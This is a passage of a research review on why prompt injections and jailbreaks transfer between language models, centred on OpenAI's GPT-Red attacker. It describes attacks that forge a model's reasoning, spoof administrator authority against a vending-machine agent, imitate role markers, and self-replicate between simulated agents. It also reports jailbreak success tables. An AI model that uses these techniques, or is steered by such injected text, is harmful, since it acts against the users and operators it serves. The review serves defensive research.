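GPT-Red has better access to the defending model than most attackers would have. It often receives the probability that the defender assigned to each token of the defender's reply, and sometimes a record of everything the defender did after reading the attack. Its success rates are therefore closer to what a developer could achieve against its own model than to what an outsider could achieve.

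### Attacks tried on other models

In an early training run, GPT-Red attacked nine fixed defenders. Wallace and colleagues then tried the attacks it had found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which the researchers took as a sign that GPT-Red had learned to tailor attacks to its target.

Another explanation is that some defenders were more robust than others. A third is luck, since an attack that worked once may fail the next time even on the same model, as many did in Gray Swan's replay. The result is also a poor guide to how well attacks could transfer, because GPT-Red's reward depended only on the defender it was attacking, so its training did not favor attacks that would work on other models.

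An attack's general method may transfer better than its exact text. GPT-Red found an attack style that imitates the target model's private reasoning, so that the model processes the attacker's text as its own earlier reasoning. Wallace and colleagues call this style fake chain-of-thought and write that it works reliably on a wide range of models.

In a second replay, the researchers tried attacks from GPT-Red's training run on GPT models it had not trained against, including earlier models up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models, but the paper does not give the success rates or specify exactly which models it is comparing them with. If the comparison is with the models on which GPT-Red developed the attacks, the retained share was as high as almost 200%.

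Human-written attacks in Gray Swan's competition also transferred well from robust models to weaker ones. If an application stays on an older model, attacks developed on that model's successors will therefore probably work on it, perhaps better than on the successors themselves. The replay provides much less evidence about transfer between companies, because OpenAI made the source models, the targets and the attacker.

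The third test involved a real product, an AI agent called Vendy that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs built the agent and let it talk to customers over Slack, set prices and order stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulated copy to practice on. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, which were to make Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to the permitted minimum of $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at that same price, and cancel another customer's order. The published attack was disguised as a message from a trusted administrator.

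The attacks also worked on the live agent, which is notable because simulated and live agents can differ in many small ways. But Wallace and colleagues say in OpenAI's announcement that the simulation closely mirrored the real system, and they don't say whether the two ran on the same model. If both did, the test shows transfer from a simulation to a deployment rather than from one model to another. The test also covered only one system, and they give no count of failed attempts. The result is still a problem for the instruction hierarchy, because a customer's message gained an administrator's authority just by claiming it. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and in July new safeguards were still being tested.

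On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had also found injections that copy themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in simulations copied the injected text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools and plans to train future models against such attacks. How far such an injection could spread would depend on transfer, since the same text has to work on every agent it reaches.

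### Direct injections against GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 was not one of GPT-Red's sparring partners. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red first, then had it write injections and mixed them into GPT-5.6's training.

The most striking gain is on fake chain-of-thought attacks by users, of which GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-5.1 was trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, but not with attacks from a strong automated attacker. So earlier hierarchy training left a model with almost no defense against one class of direct injection, even though models of the same generation did well against strings from Qwen3-4B.

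The size of the jump depends partly on how OpenAI chose the attacks. They came from an attacker that had specialized in this one trick. If it had learned the trick on GPT-5.1 or a closely related model, GPT-5.1 was bound to score badly. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from the same line of attackers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their machine-written tests are closer to the training data than the human-written Tensor Trust, on which GPT-5.6 also improved.

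In one group of tests, the attacks exploit ambiguities in a rule or in the program that checks it, so a model can fail without ranking the user's instructions above the developer's.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed against 0.05% of new direct injections from GPT-Red. This rate is an average over a broad set of tasks, so it can be much lower than the 4.1% failure rate on fake chain-of-thought attacks.

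It is hard to tell how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several releases apart and differ in general capability and other training. OpenAI had also trained its models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. According to the announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures on the hardest direct test as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. If that test is the fake chain-of-thought one, the earlier model failed about 25% of the time, and most of the improvement since GPT-5.1 came before GPT-5.6.

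In a smaller experiment that isolates the effect better, Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: one that only followed a prompt, one that could also test and revise its attacks, and one that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust to direct injections. This is good evidence that a learning attacker makes hierarchy training more effective, at least for direct injections similar to those in IH-Challenge.

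### Indirect injections against GPT-5.6

To test indirect injections, OpenAI built an internal copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. GPT-Red had not seen the competition's scenarios in training. The competition had some connection to OpenAI, since OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper on it and one of them also worked on GPT-Red.

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of these scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. The 13% is hard to reconcile with the competition's replay, which included 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine per scenario. People must therefore have beaten that model in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. OpenAI's copy may cover different scenarios, or the human figure may be an average over attacks rather than the share of scenarios that anyone broke. Either way, GPT-Red's lead over people is probably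 real but smaller than the reported gap.

GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and its average success rate per attempt fell with every release, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rates for the three versions as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the cheaper Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the smallest. Because the attacks are adaptive, these rates measure what GPT-Red can do with access to the target. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% success rate would have an even chance of at least one success after 18 tries.

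Anthropic found the reverse order for the three models with human-written attacks, which worked least often on Sol and most often on Luna. Perhaps all three learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack about equally well, and Sol, the most capable, resists unfamiliar attacks better. The gaps in OpenAI's test are also small enough that they could be noise. Either way, a model's resistance to GPT-Red is not a very good predictor of its resistance to human-written attacks.

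OpenAI also kept some of GPT-Red's attacks out of GPT-5.6's training. It ranked attacks by how often they had worked on a defender model, then trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also held back whole datasets and the entire field of agentic coding. On these sets, GPT-5.6's robustness (the share of attacks not counted as successes) ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

Surprisingly, these fixed attacks did far better than GPT-Red did when it could adapt to GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios. The main reason is probably that the fixed sets include attacks chosen for their strength, while the 3.77% figure averages over everything GPT-Red tried. Wallace and colleagues say that grading errors also keep any model from reaching 100%. Still, the low end of the range shows that a well-chosen set of prepared attacks can work on a robust model without further adjustment.

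The human-written attacks from the 2025 competition no longer worked on GPT-5.6. The grader marked one as a success, but this was an error. GPT-5.6's resistance to these attacks is little evidence that it would resist newer human attacks, given Anthropic's results on a later round.

GPT-5.6 Sol did less well on an older OpenAI test. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, notes that when the model launched in June, it scored a perfect 1.000 on injections in connected apps such as email, but 0.910 on injections in the output of other functions.

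OpenAI says the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests. The GPT-Red paper gives no refusal rates to support this, although the IH-Challenge experiments had shown how much refusal rates matter.

### The same models under jailbreaks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the next generation of models, allows a rare comparison between injections and jailbreaks. OpenAI had GPT-Red and other attack models write jailbreaks against its past models, then tried the fixed prompts on several generations without the filters it uses in production. The table converts OpenAI's refusal rates into attack success rates:

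| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 88.5% | 94.2% | 2.7% |
| Biology, severe | 87.9% | 89.7% | 1.8% |
| Violence, moderate | 77.7% | 78.4% | 5.3% |
| Violence, severe | 62.0% | 51.7% | 1.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 43.0% | 41.0% | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at resisting these jailbreaks, and slightly worse on high-risk biology, although it was OpenAI's most robust model so far against injections. Training on injections evidently did not carry over to refusing harmful requests, which fits the view that resisting injections and refusing harmful requests depend on different learned behavior. Wallace and colleagues mention that GPT-Red also had less training on jailbreaks.

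OpenAI built the set from prompts meant to break its earlier models, so the high rates are not typical of jailbreaks in general. Comparing the 94.2% with the 0.05% for direct injections therefore does not show that jailbreaks work almost two thousand times as often. The change in the rate from one model to the next is more informative than the rate for any one model.

Astra's results also show that jailbreaks that work on one OpenAI model can fail almost completely on its successor. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra had not just learned to resist one attacker.

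### GPT-6 and outside tests

OpenAI continued the GPT-Red training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and published results for a cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, on October 7. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports the latter. Expressed as attack success rates, the figures are:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, OpenAI's test, per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
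| Indirect injections, OpenAI's test, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | 2.87% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | |

The bottom row shows results from the best outside check on this kind of training. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its public competitions of early 2026 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, in coding, computer-use and tool-use scenarios. Both models came out after those competitions, so the attacks had to transfer to succeed.

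Astra did better on both indirect tests. The attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 on OpenAI's own test but only by a factor of about three on Gray Swan's, or three and a half if we convert the fifteen-attempt figures into rates per attempt and assume that attempts are independent. A model trained against GPT-Red should improve most against GPT-Red, and the smaller gain on Gray Swan's test suggests that a good part of the gain on OpenAI's test is specific to GPT-Red's attacks. Even the smaller factor may overstate the effect of the training, because OpenAI says that Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled and doesn't say whether the same was true of GPT-5.6 Sol.

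OpenAI has dropped its two older injection tests, saying that recent models have saturated them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 on one of the two. OpenAI's published evidence on injections now comes mainly from GPT-Red and Gray Swan.

If OpenAI used the same indirect-injection test in October, GPT-6 Sol was only about a quarter less vulnerable than GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly 14 times as vulnerable as Astra. All three almost never failed on direct injections. Differences between the tests alone could explain much of this gap between direct and indirect results, because OpenAI's direct tests closely resemble the tasks its models train on, whereas the indirect test uses scenarios from outside GPT-Red's training. It is therefore too early to conclude that models have learned to rank users below operators but not to distrust tool output.

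## Explanations of why a string works on one model and fails on another

The published experiments suggest six explanations for why strings transfer to some models and not others. More than one can be true at once, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| An injection's goal is narrower than general compliance | Jailbreaks transfer better than injections between the same two models |
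| Strings fit one family's tokens and training | Transfer is high within a family and low outside it |
| Models mark roles differently | Imitated role markers work best on models with similar markers |
| Hierarchy training removes simple overrides | Blunt commands fail on trained models, while text that looks like part of the task fails less often |
| Readable text carries over better than token noise | Readable strings keep more of their success than gibberish on the same target |
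| Attacks that beat a robust model exploit shared weaknesses | On any given target, attacks from robust models work better than attacks from weak ones |

### What jailbreaks have in common

Most research on why attacks transfer concerns jailbreaks, and it points to an internal signal that many of them weaken. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, for each of four open models. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Ball and colleagues averaged each model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and called the difference between the averages its refusal direction, v. If a is the activation for a plain request and a′ the activation for the same request with a suffix, the suffix's push away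 from refusal is

a · v − a′ · v

Suffixes that shifted the model's activations more transferred more often, and refusals were easier to bypass for requests that barely activated the refusal direction. Whether two requests had similar meanings mattered little.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that a correction derived from one kind of jailbreak also made dissimilar kinds less effective, and that successful jailbreaks weakened the model's internal signal that a request was harmful.

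The more similarly two models represent text, the more they seem to share such weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares 33 jailbreaks on 20 open models. Transfer was more common when a jailbreak was strong on the source model and when the two models had similar activations on harmless prompts. Transfer also increased after one model was trained to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, which suggests that similarity helps cause transfer. The paper's 2026 conference version calls this increase systematic rather than causal, a sensible change because imitation may alter more than internal similarity. The result makes it more plausible that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's outputs helped strings optimized on Vicuna work on GPT models, and that Qwen3-4B's training on a larger Qwen model had a similar effect.

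### The narrower goal

A jailbreak can succeed just by weakening refusal, whereas most injections against agents succeed only if the model makes an exact tool call. A string that loses part of its effect on a new model might therefore still elicit a harmful answer but fail to produce the right tool call.

This could explain why injections generally succeed less often than jailbreaks, but it cannot by itself explain why the same injection works on one model and fails on another. The GCG strings of Hofer and colleagues had to trigger the same tool calls on both Qwen3-32B and GPT-5, yet they often worked on Qwen3-32B and almost never on GPT-5. An easier goal doesn't guarantee transfer either, since the product-ranking text had no visible effect on GPT-5.1.

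### Strings that fit one family

Two models do not have to be alike inside for a text attack to transfer, as long as they respond alike. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show this with a simple model that turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x) and produces the output w · φ(x). A second model has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Its output is

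(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two models respond identically to every input, so any string that works on one works on the other. But if an attacker could add δ directly to each model's representation, the first model's output would shift by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which are usually different.

Models respond differently to the same string, but models in one family should respond more alike because they share tokens and training data. Gupta and colleagues optimized text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. A single attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target. There was some evidence that rates were higher when the source and target were built on the same language model.

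The GCG strings that kept working within the Qwen family fit this explanation, as does the failure of strings from Mistral and Qwen models on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a Llama model. Readable attacks fit it less well, because RL-Hammer's attacks often transferred between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Model families may also differ in the kinds of attack they resist. *Deep Noir* (2026) reports that injections that faked a boundary between messages succeeded 36% of the time on a Llama model, 14% on a Gemma model and 6.5% on OLMo, another open model. For injections disguised by encoding, the rates were 18.5%, 34% and 33.5%, so OLMo resisted faked boundaries best but was almost as vulnerable as Gemma to encoding. The tests covered only one model per family, so these differences may reflect the individual models rather than their families.

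### Imitated role markers

A string may transfer between models of one family because they usually share the markers that separate system, user and tool messages. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested injections that imitate such markers on six open models. Imitating the markers raised the average success rate from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo and from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent. Markers copied from a different model worked better the more they resembled the target's own, as this explanation predicts.

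Chang and colleagues also suggest that models with clearer markers are more vulnerable, but the evidence is mixed. They point to Grok-2, which has only light separators between messages and whose rate on InjecAgent hardly changed (16.5% to 17.7%). On AgentDojo, however, its rate tripled from 6.1% to 19.3%, a gain not far below Llama-4's.

The attack also worked on closed models, whose markers are not public, so the injected text does not have to match the markers exactly. Models may respond to text that only looks like a change of speaker.

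### Role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models infer who is speaking mainly from how text sounds. On this account, an injection succeeds when the model attributes it to a more trusted role, an error the paper calls role confusion.

Ye and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations and estimate which role it assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical web passages placed inside the markers of five different roles, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then labeled ordinary user messages as tool output. On four open models, the probes still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%. Text that sounds like a user seems to produce the same internal signal as text labeled as a user's, and style outweighed the label when the two conflicted.

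The signal also predicted which injections would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the malicious command stayed the same while the text around it varied. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most.

Another experiment used text in the fake chain-of-thought style that GPT-Red also found. On GPT-5 and its two smaller versions, this text succeeded for 17% to 52% of harmful requests, compared with at most 4% for plain requests and standard jailbreaks. Rewording the text to keep the argument but remove the style reduced the average success rate across six models from 61% to 10%.

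If role confusion is the main mechanism, a string should transfer between models that associate the same style with the same role. Results from human-written attacks slightly support this. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, fake reasoning had the highest success rate of any strategy during the competition, but in the replay it succeeded 27% of the time, while the leading strategies succeeded roughly 30% of the time. The paper suggests that models may expect reasoning in different formats, though a gap this small could have other causes.

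Probes need a model's activations, so Ye and colleagues could use them only on open models. We therefore don't know whether GPT-5 resists strings from Qwen because it attributes them to the right source or for some other reason.

### What hierarchy training removes

A model can resist an injection because it has identified where the text came from, or because the text resembles attacks it saw in training. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defenses rely on this resemblance, which they call memorization. In their agent tests, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. The same commands succeeded 56% to 70% of the time when forged reasoning accompanied them. A model that had correctly identified the text as tool output should have ignored it in both cases.

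If they are right, hierarchy training mostly teaches models to reject familiar overrides. This would explain why claims of authority often worked on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5, while text that looked like part of the task sometimes succeeded. It would also explain why GPT-5.1, despite its hierarchy training, had almost no defense against fake reasoning from users. But "memorization" is probably too strong a word, because the resistance GPT-5-Mini learned from direct conflicts also carried over to injections in tool output.

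Comparisons of models before and after instruction-hierarchy training confirm that it usually makes fixed, readable attacks less effective. A model's habit of asking for clarification before acting can also stop an attack. *Learning to Inject* found that Claude Haiku 4.5 did this consistently and GPT-5 did it often. Hierarchy training cannot help when the software around the model labels untrusted text as a user or system message. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this flaw in six coding agents.

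### Readable text and token noise

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* compares 33 jailbreaks, and its results support the idea that readable text transfers better. Jailbreaks that gave the model a persona transferred far more often than those that hid the request in a cipher. The paper's explanation is that natural language acts on representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. However, ciphers are an imperfect stand-in for GCG strings because they also fail on any model that can't decode them.

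The evidence for injections is mixed. Human-written attacks did far better than GCG strings on Gemini models, but attacks from a Qwen model did no better than GCG strings on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strings containing meaningless text can also transfer. *Learning to Inject* describes a recurring nonsense fragment in its transferred strings that worked on up to 70 task pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fragment followed a readable instruction, so it is unclear how much it contributed.

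Readability is also hard to separate from attack strength. Hofer and colleagues' readable TAP attacks beat their GCG strings on the source model, so the TAP attacks might have transferred better even if readability made no difference.

### Attacks that beat robust models

Gray Swan's replay is the best-known evidence that attacks on robust models exploit common weaknesses. Some jailbreak studies also found that attacks transfer better from more resistant models to less resistant ones than the other way around. Ball and colleagues found that GCG suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on the less resistant Qwen 2.5 than suffixes from Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that prompts developed on OpenAI's o4-mini transferred better to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max than the reverse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, warns that access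 to advanced models puts weaker ones at greater risk of transferred attacks.

Asymmetric transfer between two models is weak evidence that the source model matters, because a difference in the targets' robustness could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose every attack worked 50% of the time on a weak model and 5% of the time on a robust one, whichever model it was optimized on. Attacks would then transfer from the robust model to the weak one ten times as often as in the other direction.

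Comparing attacks from different sources on the same target is more informative, and the replay allows this. On Claude Opus 4.5, attacks from Sonnet 4.5 sometimes worked, while attacks from a Qwen model never did. The source therefore seems to matter, although the two sets of attacks covered different scenarios.

RL-Hammer reports an exception to this pattern. Its attack model trained against GPT-5-mini, a robust target, learned to beat that model but rarely succeeded on GPT-4o, while the one trained against the more vulnerable Gemini 2.5 Flash usually succeeded there. An attack can evidently beat a robust model by exploiting a weakness that other models lack.

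### Differences that change together

GPT-5 differs from Qwen3-4B in family, capability, role markers and hierarchy training, so several explanations fit its resistance equally well. The table shows what changed in five comparisons, except for role markers, which usually change with the model family.

| Comparison | Family | Capability | Hierarchy training | Success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG strings, Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-235B | Same | Higher | Unclear | 40–62% |
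| GCG strings, Qwen3-4B to GPT-5 | Different | Much higher | More | Under 5% |
| Ranking text, Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B | Different | Similar | Unclear | 94% |
| Ranking text, Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.1 | Different | Much higher | More | None visible |
| Human-written attacks, Qwen3-8B before and after training | Same | Similar | Added | 66% |

The GCG strings worked on Qwen3-235B, but capability could still matter because GPT-5 is more capable. Only the Qwen3-8B comparison isolates the effect of hierarchy training, and it used human-written attacks rather than optimized strings. The GPT-5-Mini results don't show whether extra training stops optimized strings, because the strings from Qwen3-4B already failed on the model without that training.

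Comparing many models has not settled the question either. Across the competition's 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (r = −0.31) between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. This may be right, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.3. Within the Claude family, more capable models were also more robust. "Training" also includes several things that could each matter, such as hierarchy training, safety training and practice on known attacks.

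A company could isolate the effect of hierarchy training by testing the same outside strings on copies of one model saved before and after that training. Some of the strings would have to work on the earlier copy, or there would be no effect to measure.
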